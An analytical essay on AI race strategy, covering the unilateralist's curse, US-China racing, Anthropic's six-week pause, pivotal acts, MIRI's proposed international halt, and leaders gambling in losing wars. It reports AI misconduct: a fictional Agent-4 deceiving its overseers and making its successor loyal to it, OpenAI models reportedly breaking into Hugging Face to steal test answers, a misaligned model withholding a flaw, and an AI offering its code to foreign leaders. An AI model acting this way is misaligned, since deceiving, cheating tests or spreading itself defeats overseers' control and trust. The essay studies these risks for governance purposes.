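The curse also worsens the deployment problem. The two developers above each had reason to release their AI once they put the chance of a rival's release at about 45%. If there were seven such developers, each with a 10% chance of error, any one of them would face a 47% chance that at least one of the other six would err. A developer that had judged correctly might then release its AI because of the risk that another would get it wrong.

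The calculation assumes that errors are independent. Developers use similar tests and read the same research, so they may make the same errors. If all five relied on one faulty test, the chance of a wrongful release would stay at 10%, though all five might release at once.

Developers can reduce this risk by sharing their data and reasoning. Each can also demand stronger evidence before acting, since being the only one in favour is a sign of error. In an example by Bostrom and colleagues, an actor deciding alone should go ahead if its estimate of the benefit is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations above zero with two actors, and to one standard deviation with four.

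If release required votes from at least three of the five developers, the chance of a wrongful release would fall from 41% to under 1%. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a reply to Bostrom and colleagues, argues that rational and unselfish actors may avoid some of these mistakes without a vote, but agrees that majority voting does far better. However, rivals have to accept the result. A company that believed a competitor was lying about its AI would be unlikely to let that competitor vote on whether the company could release its own.

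Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, faced an early version of the problem in 1939, when he realised that splitting uranium atoms might set off a chain reaction and make an enormously powerful bomb. He first decided to tell nobody, but when war broke out he feared that Germany was working on such a bomb, so he told colleagues. A 1940 memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls did more to get the British bomb project going, although Bostrom and colleagues credit Rotblat with starting it. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, and Germany never came close to a bomb.

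Another reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, objects that people who acted without general consent have mostly done good, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede history doesn't clearly support their principle. This is a fair objection to asking scientists or journalists to conform. It is much weaker for an AI that might kill everyone, because the world has survived every past mistake, so the average result of acting alone in the past doesn't account for a mistake that no one survives.

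### A two-month lead in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, turns these pressures into a story. Researchers at a fictional American company, OpenBrain, find signs that its strongest AI, Agent-4, is misaligned. Agent-4 already does much of the company's research, so an oversight committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using it internally. The evidence is worrying but inconclusive, and the leading Chinese project is only about two months behind.

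AI 2027 has an ending for each choice. In the first, the committee keeps using Agent-4. The successor it designs is loyal to Agent-4, and the AIs eventually kill almost everyone. In the second, the committee restricts Agent-4, investigators confirm that it was deceiving them, and the company builds new systems whose reasoning people can read. The government also gives the company computing power from other American developers so that it can slow down and still stay ahead of China.

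The story illustrates the formula for the leader's safety, though it can't show which way a real committee would vote. A two-month lead is a small Δ, and the second ending works only because the government increases it. A government without spare computing power to hand over would have to reduce enmity instead, or accept the risk.

In 2025, the five authors moved their own forecasts for such AI to later dates. A committee might therefore face the decision later, but it would be hard for the same reasons. Larsen, one of the five, and colleagues published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists it among proposals for international restrictions or a moratorium. Such an agreement would try to keep the committee from ever facing the choice.

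### The case for staying ahead of China

Many American politicians and technology executives say that the United States and China are already in such a race. The best-known argument for winning it comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He wrote in June 2024 that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to make its AI safe, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. He also feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could become permanent.

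The race model partly supports this. In the model, a leader's safety is Δ/*e*, the lead divided by enmity, so doubling the lead doubles safety. But if the effort to double the lead also doubles enmity, safety stays the same. Much of the disagreement is about whether the lead or enmity would grow faster.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing isn't in a country's own interest, because its supporters overestimate the benefits of winning and because racing makes an opponent more likely to race. They reject what they describe as the supporters' view, that the race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

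Each of the two developers at the start of this section wanted to release its AI only if it expected the other to, so a believable promise to hold back would have been enough to stop both. This wasn't a prisoner's dilemma, where such a promise would make release more tempting because the other side would be giving up its chance to win. Which situation a real race resembles depends on what the winner would gain. A promise from China would not remove the temptation if the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the world safely, but there would be little temptation if that country would probably lose control of the AI.

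Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in an AI race. First, the United States might lose. Second, the race might provoke a war. A government that thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage could attack first, and much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which the United States and China might already fight over. Third, either side might lose control of its AI, because racing takes time and money away from safety research and discourages cooperation on it.

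They also quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's warning that officials in a race might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. The three compare this with "Better dead than Red", the Cold War slogan of people who thought losing to communism was worse than risking nuclear war. In the race model, such people would have an *e* of 1 or more.

The argument changes for anyone who thinks losing the race is much less bad than extinction. Suppose racing would cut the chance of a Chinese victory from 60% to 30%, and an official thinks such a victory would be a tenth as bad as extinction. Racing is then worthwhile only if it adds less than three percentage points to the chance of extinction. To justify adding ten points, the official would have to think a Chinese victory is at least a third as bad as extinction.

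Aschenbrenner's plan also makes several assumptions that Rendall and colleagues doubt. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and then either accept American terms or be defeated by the United States with acceptable losses. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help an American dictator. The most damaging doubt is whether the American government would use its lead for safety work, because the lead wouldn't make anyone safer otherwise. The present administration has shown little interest in whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

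Whether China is racing is also uncertain. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they say China's public statements don't sound like those of a country trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American actors have constructed almost all of the race narrative. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain if officials believe the narrative. The United States has also behaved inconsistently, for example by allowing the chipmaker Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

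From outside, a secret Chinese project would look much the same as no project at all, so the lack of public evidence proves little. But that lack still matters for an emergency decision, because an American developer that released its AI to beat a Chinese rush to build advanced AI might provoke one that hadn't yet begun.

The United States could also make a Chinese AI less dangerous. During the Cold War it shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest similarly sharing methods for aligning AI, since no country gains if a rival loses control. In the example of the two developers, suppose one gave the other a technique that cut the risk from the other's AI from 40% to 15%. The first developer's threshold would then be 8%, even if the other were certain to release its AI. The first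 developer puts the risk from its own AI at 10%, so it should keep that AI confined.

A less discussed danger is that the AI might exploit the rivalry. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that a superintelligence could offer copies of its code to other countries' leaders, preferably those with "little to lose and a lot to gain". A government losing a race or a war would be an obvious choice. Confining an AI in one country protects nobody if another country is willing to run a copy.

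### September and November 2026

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in *Hey Dario*, a hostile 2026 editorial in the Washington Free Beacon). *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had disagreed two days earlier.

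President Trump's answer was "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and he insisted that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with him. But Amodei had not asked the United States to give up its lead, and his essay said that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". It isn't clear how a small advantage in the best model would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

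An AI strong enough to decide a contest between great powers would also be harder to stop. A weaker AI might be controllable, but losing the race to build it would be less of an emergency.

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that no safety incident caused the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

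By those figures, the delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the American lead over China. Anthropic would lose a much larger share of its lead over its American competitors, and one of them might overtake it. So competition with China, which companies often give as a reason for not slowing down, is a weaker reason against a six-week delay than competition among American companies.

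Any estimate of the gap is rough because companies don't release their strongest models. Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far stronger than their public ones, so comparing public models could understate the American lead, unless Chinese companies are holding back as much.

A single company can do little to slow the industry while its competitors carry on, but it can use six weeks to make its own model weights harder to steal, which helps even if no other company waits.

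In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train, test and guard their models, so it should not be treated as a roll of the dice with fixed odds. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the laws Amodei proposes, including required risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside companies, and a speed limit on AI that improves its successors. Under laws like these, each American company would lose less ground by slowing down because its domestic rivals would have to slow down too. The laws would not bind Chinese companies, so the lead over China would still limit how much extra time they could provide.

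### Giving defenders a head start

A developer that expects others to build a dangerous AI can also help the likely victims prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company decided not to make it generally available, but gave access to large technology companies and organisations that maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic said Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in the operating system OpenBSD.

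Anthropic gave people a dangerous model on the grounds that others would soon have one as good, which resembles the argument for desperate release. But it chose users who could reduce the threat, and it could withdraw their access later. If a company published the weights for the same reason, attackers would get the model at the same time as defenders.

How much defenders gain depends on how long the head start lasts. If defenders could find and repair a fifth of the remaining serious flaws each month, they would repair about half in a three-month head start. In six months, the shorter of Amodei's figures for the lead over China, they would repair about three-quarters. Even then, an attacker might need only one of the flaws that remained. Many hospitals and small firms install repairs late, and attackers can study a published repair to find the flaw it fixes, then exploit that flaw on machines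 that haven't been updated.

Choosing who can use the AI is also difficult, because each additional organisation can repair more software but also gives thieves another place to steal access. Twelve trustworthy companies might leave most of the world's software unchecked, but a group of twelve thousand would almost certainly include a few that an enemy had already broken into.

Early access for defenders protects people mainly against human attackers. If the model itself is misaligned, its developer has let it closely inspect the software that banks, phones and power stations depend on. Such a model could report nine flaws and withhold a tenth. Having another company's model inspect the same code would help, as long as the two models didn't miss the same flaws or share the same aims.

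Governments can also shorten a head start. In June 2026, according to Parekh, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. A government may have good reasons for such an order, for instance if it thinks an enemy is using the model. But an order that also shuts out defenders gives attackers time to catch up, and twenty days is about a ninth of a six-month lead.

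## The argument for a pivotal act

A head start for defenders lasts months, and rival developers are still working when it ends. A more drastic idea, which its supporters call a pivotal act, is to use a powerful AI to stop all of them permanently. People who accept this argument may tolerate an enormous risk from the AI because they expect everyone to die otherwise.

The idea comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, in 2000. The usual reference, *Pivotal act* on the AI alignment website Arbital, defines pivotal acts more broadly, as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Researchers once used "pivotal" for disasters on that scale too, but by late 2021 they used it only for good events.

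The entry keeps the definition narrow so that researchers can't justify an easy project by a roundabout argument. Someone might argue, for instance, that a paper on unemployed truck drivers helps humanity survive because unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries start arms races. Neither curing cancer nor proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, would be pivotal, because neither would solve the alignment problem.

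A pivotal act does not have to stop anyone else from building AI. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI copies the brains of fifty researchers into software and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. The copies could then do a century of work on AI alignment in under four days, during which competitors would make little progress.

### The premises

Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect that AI will kill everyone. It can be set out in four steps:

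1. Other developers will soon be able to build an AI that kills everyone, and one of them will do it.
2. Persuasion, agreements and laws won't stop them all in time.
3. A powerful AI could stop them by carrying out one limited task.
4. So a careful team that has such an AI should use it for that task, even if the AI is far from safe.

Yudkowsky guessed that within two years of the leading developer becoming able to destroy the world, five others would be able to do so too. A careful team can't solve this by building only harmless AI because, he wrote, building something as safe as a sponge doesn't prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

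His example of a sufficient act was "burn all GPUs", meaning that an AI would build tiny machines to find and destroy the chips that developers use to train AI. He said he didn't advocate this and meant it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the AI would have to be. He chose it because he could disown it. He thought every known pivotal act was too extreme for public debate.

Yudkowsky did not think that any team had a suitable AI, and most of *AGI Ruin* explains why existing methods would not produce one. So the fourth step isn't advice to release an existing system. But a team that accepted the first three steps, and had a powerful AI it only half understood, could easily read it that way.

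### How much risk would be acceptable

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He doesn't present this as the highest risk he would accept. In the same passage, he says that if anyone survives, the developers have solved alignment, and that a team able to get the risk below near-certainty could probably get it under 5% with slightly more effort.

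The formula for the release threshold shows why a sane person might accept such odds:

| Chance that another developer's AI kills everyone | Threshold if the act would certainly stop the others | Threshold if it would remove half the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.5% |

If the danger is 99%, an AI as risky as Yudkowsky's figure allows is easily worth releasing. Someone who puts the danger at 10% should refuse even an AI one-fifth as risky if it would only halve the danger.

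The argument from desperation is stronger for a pivotal act than it is in a war. The formula assumes that the two disasters are equally bad. That is true here, because either would kill everyone, but it was false in the war example, where the AI could kill a hundred times as many people as the enemy. People in neutral countries would also gain if the act worked, so their threshold is no longer zero, although nobody would have asked for their consent.

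This argument has a different weakness, because the two risks have the same cause. If alignment is so difficult that a rival's AI would be 99% likely to kill everyone, a careful team using similar methods might get its own risk down only to 97%. That is below the threshold, so the formula favours release, but the chance of survival rises only from 1% to 3%. An international agreement with a 5% chance of stopping every developer would raise it to about 6%. A team in this position learns very little from passing the threshold and needs to compare release with other unlikely ways to survive.

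### Whether the rivals are deadly and the law is useless

The first premise is more plausible about how quickly others would catch up than about what would happen next. By Amodei's figures, the leading American companies are months apart, a shorter gap than Yudkowsky's two years. But estimates of the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe range from about 5% to 90%, and only a minority consider catastrophe nearly certain.

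The premise also assumes that a safe AI couldn't protect people unless it shut the others down. In a discussion of the idea, a commenter suggested that a safe AI could design vaccines, deter attackers by threatening to disable any AI that tried to harm many people, and help countries reach agreements. The commenter conceded that a careful leading developer might spend so much time on safety that a less careful one overtook it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic about relying on defence, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, look much easier to use than to defend against.

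The second premise looked stronger in 2022 than it does now. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a test they were taking, Fortune reported that AI companies wanted the government to step in. Experts told the magazine that no company could credibly slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted an OpenAI employee, Leo Gao: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." By September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that racing forward at all costs seemed "absurd", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

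None of this is law, and a lot of money is at stake on the other side. Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the stock market depends on hopes for AI. So the premise has not been refuted, but a team that took it for granted in 2022, when few politicians had considered the subject, would now have to argue for it.

### Whether the AI could be safe enough

The third premise requires an AI strong enough to stop every other developer and safe enough to trust with the job. Arbital treats this as the central problem in building a limited AI. It's easy to make a perfectly safe AI that can't do anything pivotal, and the entry gives Google Maps as an example.

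Yudkowsky answered that "there are no pivotal weak acts". If a harmless AI could stop every other developer, people could probably do it already without AI. Other developers don't want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as the team trying to stop them. The team therefore needs an AI that can do things its members could not work out, and such an AI is dangerous if its aims are wrong.

Practice wouldn't help much. A developer can train an AI on millions of attempts at a harmless task, but not on repeated attempts to destroy the world's chips, because people would notice the first failure. The AI would have to learn good behaviour on safe tasks and keep to it on a very different and dangerous one. Yudkowsky also expected some problems, such as an AI deliberately deceiving its developers, to appear only once the AI was highly capable.

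MIRI (2017) had earlier described what success might require. A project would build an AI with only the abilities needed to end the period of danger, and humanity could then decide about its future without hurrying. The project would need tight security, trustworthy leaders, a commitment to the common good, and a lead long enough to spend a lot of time on safety. Its developers would need to be able to say what problems each part of the system was working on. MIRI did not believe any existing project met all these conditions. A later post, *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, said that this was the scenario MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, and that MIRI was not planning to build such an AI itself.

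If insiders are right that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning, developers in 2026 don't meet the condition about understanding their systems. An emergency would also make the other conditions harder to meet, because a team with a long lead and plenty of time wouldn't be desperate.

The task also probably couldn't stay limited. Destroying every advanced chip once would only delay other developers until the factories made more. To keep the danger away, somebody would have to watch the factories, and probably the research, for as long as alignment remained unsolved. Barnett and Scher think that could take decades. If an AI did the watching and had a 1% chance each year of going disastrously wrong, the risk over thirty years would be about 26%, so a team that counted only the risk on the day of the act would badly underestimate the total.

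Rob Bensinger of MIRI preferred a milder act, similar to Arbital's example of the fifty researchers. An AI would make software copies of a team's best thinkers, and thousands of these copies would monitor AI projects around the world and intervene only where something dangerous was about to happen. This would destroy far less property, but it would require trusting an AI to copy human minds accurately, and the rest of the world would have to accept being policed by the copies.

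### Critch's objections

In April 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch published the best-known criticism, *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*. Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first group to build a safe AGI should forcibly shut down all the others. The methods Critch had in mind included hacking competitors' computers, destroying their hardware with tiny robots, running mass media campaigns against them, and making threats. Critch agreed that AGI could cause extinction and that an unsafe project would probably appear if everyone were allowed to continue, but objected to forcibly shutting projects down. Much of the objection concerned harm that the plan would do before anyone carried it out.

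Other developers would hear of the plan, for example from staff who changed jobs. They would fear for their property and perhaps their lives, and would have a stronger reason to finish first. A plan to confront the whole world would also attract people willing to break ordinary rules, and the team would see new recruits with doubts as potential traitors. If the team got a powerful AI, its members would want to use it before competitors could defend themselves, and could act rashly as a result.

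A calculation shows when these harms outweigh the benefit. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some developer's AI kills everyone. One team plans a pivotal act using an AI that has a 20% chance of killing everyone but would otherwise stop all the others. The team has a 10% chance of getting the opportunity to use it. Rivals learn of the plan and hurry, which raises the danger from their systems to 60%. The plan then lowers humanity's chance of survival from 50% to 44%. It does more harm than good unless the team has at least a 25% chance of getting its opportunity.

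If the opportunity came, the team would be right to take it, because doing so would raise the chance of survival from 40% to 80%. Planning a pivotal act can therefore be a mistake even when carrying it out would be right, and a team that considers only the final choice will miss this.

The result is different for a pessimist. If the danger is already 99% and a failed attempt would raise it to 99.5%, the same team improves the chance of survival from 1% to about 8%. The harms Critch describes are real in both cases, but someone who expects to die anyway has little reason to care about making rivals more reckless.

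Critch also objected that the argument assumes one company must do everything itself. Well before it has AGI, a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities. It could show these to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible, and the outsiders could then help regulate the technology. Critch did want humanity to have ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping onto the internet, but he thought AI companies should not be the ones planning to build them.

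One commenter replied that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that people who favour pivotal acts know about the United Nations but don't expect to persuade it. This is a fair description of the disagreement, and the events of 2026 give each side some support. The attack on Hugging Face changed minds much as Critch had predicted, but most of the people calling for restraint already worked in AI, and governments have been slower to act.

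### Pivotal processes

Two months later Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* proposed an alternative, in which many institutions each make part of the large change of direction that humanity may need. Critch's example was an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to disable computers that appear to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies agreed to design, build and install different parts. Critch admitted that such a process would be very hard to coordinate, but thought it safer because the world would change piece by piece and nobody would have reason to fear a sudden takeover.

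Yudkowsky asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that a vague plan only sounds less frightening. His questions apply equally to a pivotal act that has to last for decades. Somebody would have to control the AI that guarded the factories, and some countries would refuse to let it in.

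Other commenters raised practical problems. One asked whether a system based in the United States would fire at a computer in China or Russia if it detected a rogue AI there. Another pointed out that imprecise detection would either shut down harmless computers everywhere or miss the rogue AI. Precise detection would probably need constant updates, and a clever AI could attack the people who wrote them.

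Bensinger replied that "safer" can mean two things. When American regulators blocked Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm that faulty tests could do, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a careful project that refuses to attempt a pivotal act is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but a disaster may become more likely overall. Bensinger was happy to consider processes too, and objected mainly to making pivotal acts shameful to discuss. If a pivotal act turns out to be necessary, people who have debated it for years should do better than people who think of it at the last minute.

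This is a good reason for open discussion, but it doesn't answer Critch's worry about a laboratory that adopts the plan. A company with a powerful AI and a private plan to disable its competitors would frighten people much more than academics who study pivotal acts do.

A third view was that the idea of a pivotal act draws attention to heroic actions and away from gradual improvement. The commenter gave the example of a process that might lead 20% of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. If that meant 20% of those still unconvinced, about a third would remain unconvinced after five years. Whether that reduction counts as success depends on the first premise. It would be a great improvement if the danger grows with the number of careless developers, but not if a single one is enough to kill everybody.

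### MIRI's turn to an international halt

MIRI stopped treating a pivotal act as its main hope. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it had until recently put much more hope in using aligned AI to stop the spread of AGI than in an international agreement, because the difficulties of an agreement were so obvious. It changed its mind because it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because the public and politicians took the danger more seriously after the release of ChatGPT than it had expected. MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan it knew of looked worse.

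This is the comparison of long shots described earlier. MIRI lowered its estimate of what a careful team could achieve and raised its estimate of what governments could, but it was no less worried about rival developers. By the end of 2024, it considered an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended the most advanced AI research (MIRI, 2024).

Some people disputed the pessimism about alignment. A commenter on the strategy update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the central problem, so their failure is weak evidence that it can't be solved. Lisa Thiergart of MIRI also dissented in a footnote, arguing that research would remain the institute's greater strength. If they are right, an aligned AI may still be built in time, though a team would need much better evidence of success than any developer has now.

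*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement that would start with the United States and China. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), it would ban any training run above 10²⁴ calculations, less than a tenth of what GPT-4 used. Owners of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, worth very roughly $500,000, would have to move them to monitored sites. The agreement would also restrict research on better algorithms. It is meant to stop progress in both hardware and software. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky had written that restraint by the leading developers would only buy time unless both stopped everywhere.

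It also keeps part of the pivotal act. Article XII would allow members to use targeted cyberattacks or military force against anyone trying to build superintelligence, but only in an emergency or after other methods had failed. They would have to limit harm to bystanders, explain their reasons publicly and stop once the project stopped, and a council of member states would review their actions. This is close to what Critch wanted, because governments would destroy the hardware openly with ordinary weapons, and nobody would need to release a dangerous AI.

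Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war that killed hundreds of millions of people. An agreement that includes every nuclear power would make this less likely, but the hardest cases would be countries that refused to join or had secretly broken the rules. Scher and colleagues, who published the proposal in conference proceedings in July 2026, thought it would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it immediately, but said that the political will did not exist and that progress in AI could make the agreement less effective.

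### Decisive action by a state or a company

Few people in 2025 and 2026 argued openly that a company should disable all its rivals. The idea survived in proposals for the United States to build the most powerful AI first and use it to gain lasting control over AI development elsewhere. Barnett and Scher call this a US National Project and trace it to writings by Aschenbrenner and Amodei. They compare it with three other possibilities and rate the dangers of each:

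| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These are the judgements of two MIRI researchers who favour a halt and concede it would be difficult to bring about. The low ratings are for a halt that works, so a government would also have to consider how likely it is to fail. But the table helps to show why a national project has the weaknesses of a pivotal act. The United States would need to stay ahead, make its AI safe and then use its lead to gain control over everyone else, without provoking an attack.

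According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), foreign governments that feared for their countries' survival might accept even a risk of nuclear war to stop an American AI. This extends Critch's warning about hostile rivals to countries with armies. A government can cause that fear just by looking capable of a pivotal act, even if it isn't planning one.

Other writers want a company to act alone by halting development instead. *A frontier AI company should shut down* proposes that a leading developer close and announce that it did so because nobody knows how to make its product safe. Developers often say that stopping would be useless, since someone else would build the same thing. The essay argues that politicians would probably not ignore a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that shut down as a warning. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a 2026 post, criticises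 Anthropic for saying that it can't pause alone because less cautious developers would overtake it, arguing that this overlooks many of the other effects a pause could have.

Both proposals depend on the second premise being false and on governments acting if the warning is dramatic enough. If governments don't act, a more reckless developer may take the lead. Closing for good would be hard to undo, because competitors would hire the staff, but a company that only paused could resume work after a few months if nobody listened.

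## When the threat is defeat in war

A government losing a war is unlikely to shut down the AI that might save it. Its leaders may also accept worse odds than its citizens would, because leaders who lose a war often lose office, and sometimes their freedom or their lives.

### Gambling for resurrection

Citizens rarely know enough to judge whether a war was a good idea, so they judge their leaders by how it turns out. Removing leaders who lose wars discourages reckless leaders from starting them. But Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, use a formal model to show that once a war is going badly, a leader who would lose office if it ended now has a reason to fight on, even when well-informed citizens would stop. They call this "gambling for resurrection".

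In *Risky but Rational*, Goemans and Fey (2008) get a similar result without assuming that leaders hide anything from the public. In their model, a leader stays in office if more than half of an influential group of *n* people supports them. The war's outcome *x* ranges from 0 for total defeat to 1 for total victory, and each member supports the leader with probability *x*. The leader's chance of staying in office is then roughly Φ[√*n*(*x* − ½)], where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This curve is S-shaped, nearly flat when the outcome is very bad or very good and steep in between.

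With a group of 200 and an expected outcome of 0.45, the leader has a 24% chance of staying in office. Suppose a new weapon offers an even chance of 0.3 or 0.6. The average outcome is still 0.45, but the leader's chance rises to 46%, because 0.6 would almost certainly save them and 0.3 is little worse for them than 0.45. An equally large gamble would lower the chance of a leader who expects 0.55 from 76% to 54%.

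Goemans and Fey study gambles that leave the average outcome unchanged, but under their formula a leader can also gain from gambles that lower it. A weapon with a 40% chance of an outcome of 0.6 and a 60% chance of 0.1 lowers the average to 0.30, yet it raises the first leader's chance of survival from 24% to 37%. An AI that might save the country or ruin it could be a gamble of this kind, and a leader who fully understood the risk could still want to release it.

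### Germany's gamble in January 1917

Goemans and Fey's main example is Germany's decision to let its submarines sink any ship near Britain without warning. By the end of 1916, German politicians and generals agreed that the country couldn't hold out much longer. Submarines might force Britain to make peace, but they would probably also bring the United States into the war. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had long opposed the plan as an all-or-nothing gamble with Germany's existence as a great power. But the generals insisted that nothing else could win the war in time, and his own position depended on theirs, so he gave way in January 1917.

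The generals played down the danger of American intervention when they spoke to politicians, but were franker among themselves. After they met the navy's chief of staff on 8 January, the day before the final decision, Field Marshal Hindenburg summed up: "We count upon war with America". The United States declared war in April 1917. Germany asked for an armistice the following year, and a revolution removed the Kaiser.

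Germany's rulers thought they needed a profitable peace because they had refused political reform and had nothing else to offer the working class. A moderate defeat therefore threatened them almost as much as a crushing one. Britain's leaders were prepared to extend the vote, so the terms of peace mattered less to them.

Britain also knew that the submarine campaign might be coming. Its new prime minister, David Lloyd George, still demanded full reparations and the removal of Prussia's "military caste", which would have required Germany's leaders to give up power. In Goemans and Fey's account, the British preferred to let Germany gamble rather than offer a settlement generous enough to make the gamble unnecessary.

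In the imaginary war, an enemy that announces it will hang the country's rulers gives them a reason to release the laboratory's AI, and an offer of safe exile could remove that reason. The offer may seem unjust to the people those rulers attacked, but if the AI could kill everyone, the winning side and every neutral country have a strong interest in letting the rulers survive defeat.

### Whether losing leaders really gamble

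The best statistical support comes from civil wars. *Leader Incentives and Civil War Outcomes* (Prorok 2015) counts leaders as responsible for a war if they held power when it began or had political or family ties to the person who did. Compared with leaders who took over later without such ties, responsible leaders were 65% to 96% more likely to be punished, for example by exile or death, if they did badly. They were also 69% less likely to make concessions, and their wars were about four times as likely to end in either major victory or total defeat. Prorok (2018) argues that these leaders' incentive to gamble also makes civil wars last longer. *Peace at What Price?* (Croco) also finds that leaders who are to blame for a war tend to prolong it.

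These comparisons can't fully separate the leader's incentives from the reasons the leader is still in power. A country that has decided to stop fighting may choose a new leader to make peace. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev raises this problem in a review of two books on how wars end, one by Elizabeth Stanley and one by Dan Reiter. The books also give conflicting explanations of why the two sides kept fighting through the last fifteen months of the Korean War, when the front was deadlocked and the treatment of prisoners was the only obstacle to a ceasefire. Stanley thinks Stalin was benefiting from the war and kept the Chinese in it. Reiter thinks the Americans feared that returning all their prisoners would strengthen the enemy. Slantchev finds neither account fully convincing and warns that scholars with a loose theory find it hard to resist interpreting history to fit it.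 Goemans and Fey admit that models like theirs are very hard to test, and claim only to show their mechanism at work in one important case.

The type of government seems to affect whether leaders gamble when they are losing a war, though researchers have revised their view of how. In *War and Punishment*, Goemans argued that both democracies and autocracies tend to withdraw, while regimes in between, such as imperial Germany, gamble. In a later article, *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, Debs and Goemans argue that the outcome of a conflict has relatively little effect on whether democratic leaders keep office, which leaves them freer to compromise. But in Valenzuela Correa and Smith's model of how disputes begin (*Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, 2025), democratic leaders gamble when they face an unusually high risk of losing power.

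Weisiger's *Logics of War* (2013) gives the most serious reason to doubt that selfish leaders cause the worst gambles. About 10% of wars between states have been both long and intense, and they account for 86% of battle deaths over the past two centuries. Weisiger blames these wars mainly on distrust. One side fears that the enemy will grow stronger and break any agreement, or concludes that the enemy is aggressive by nature and must be destroyed. Leaders who fight on only to save themselves usually can't sustain such a war, because the public ignores their orders or replaces them as it learns how badly the war is going.

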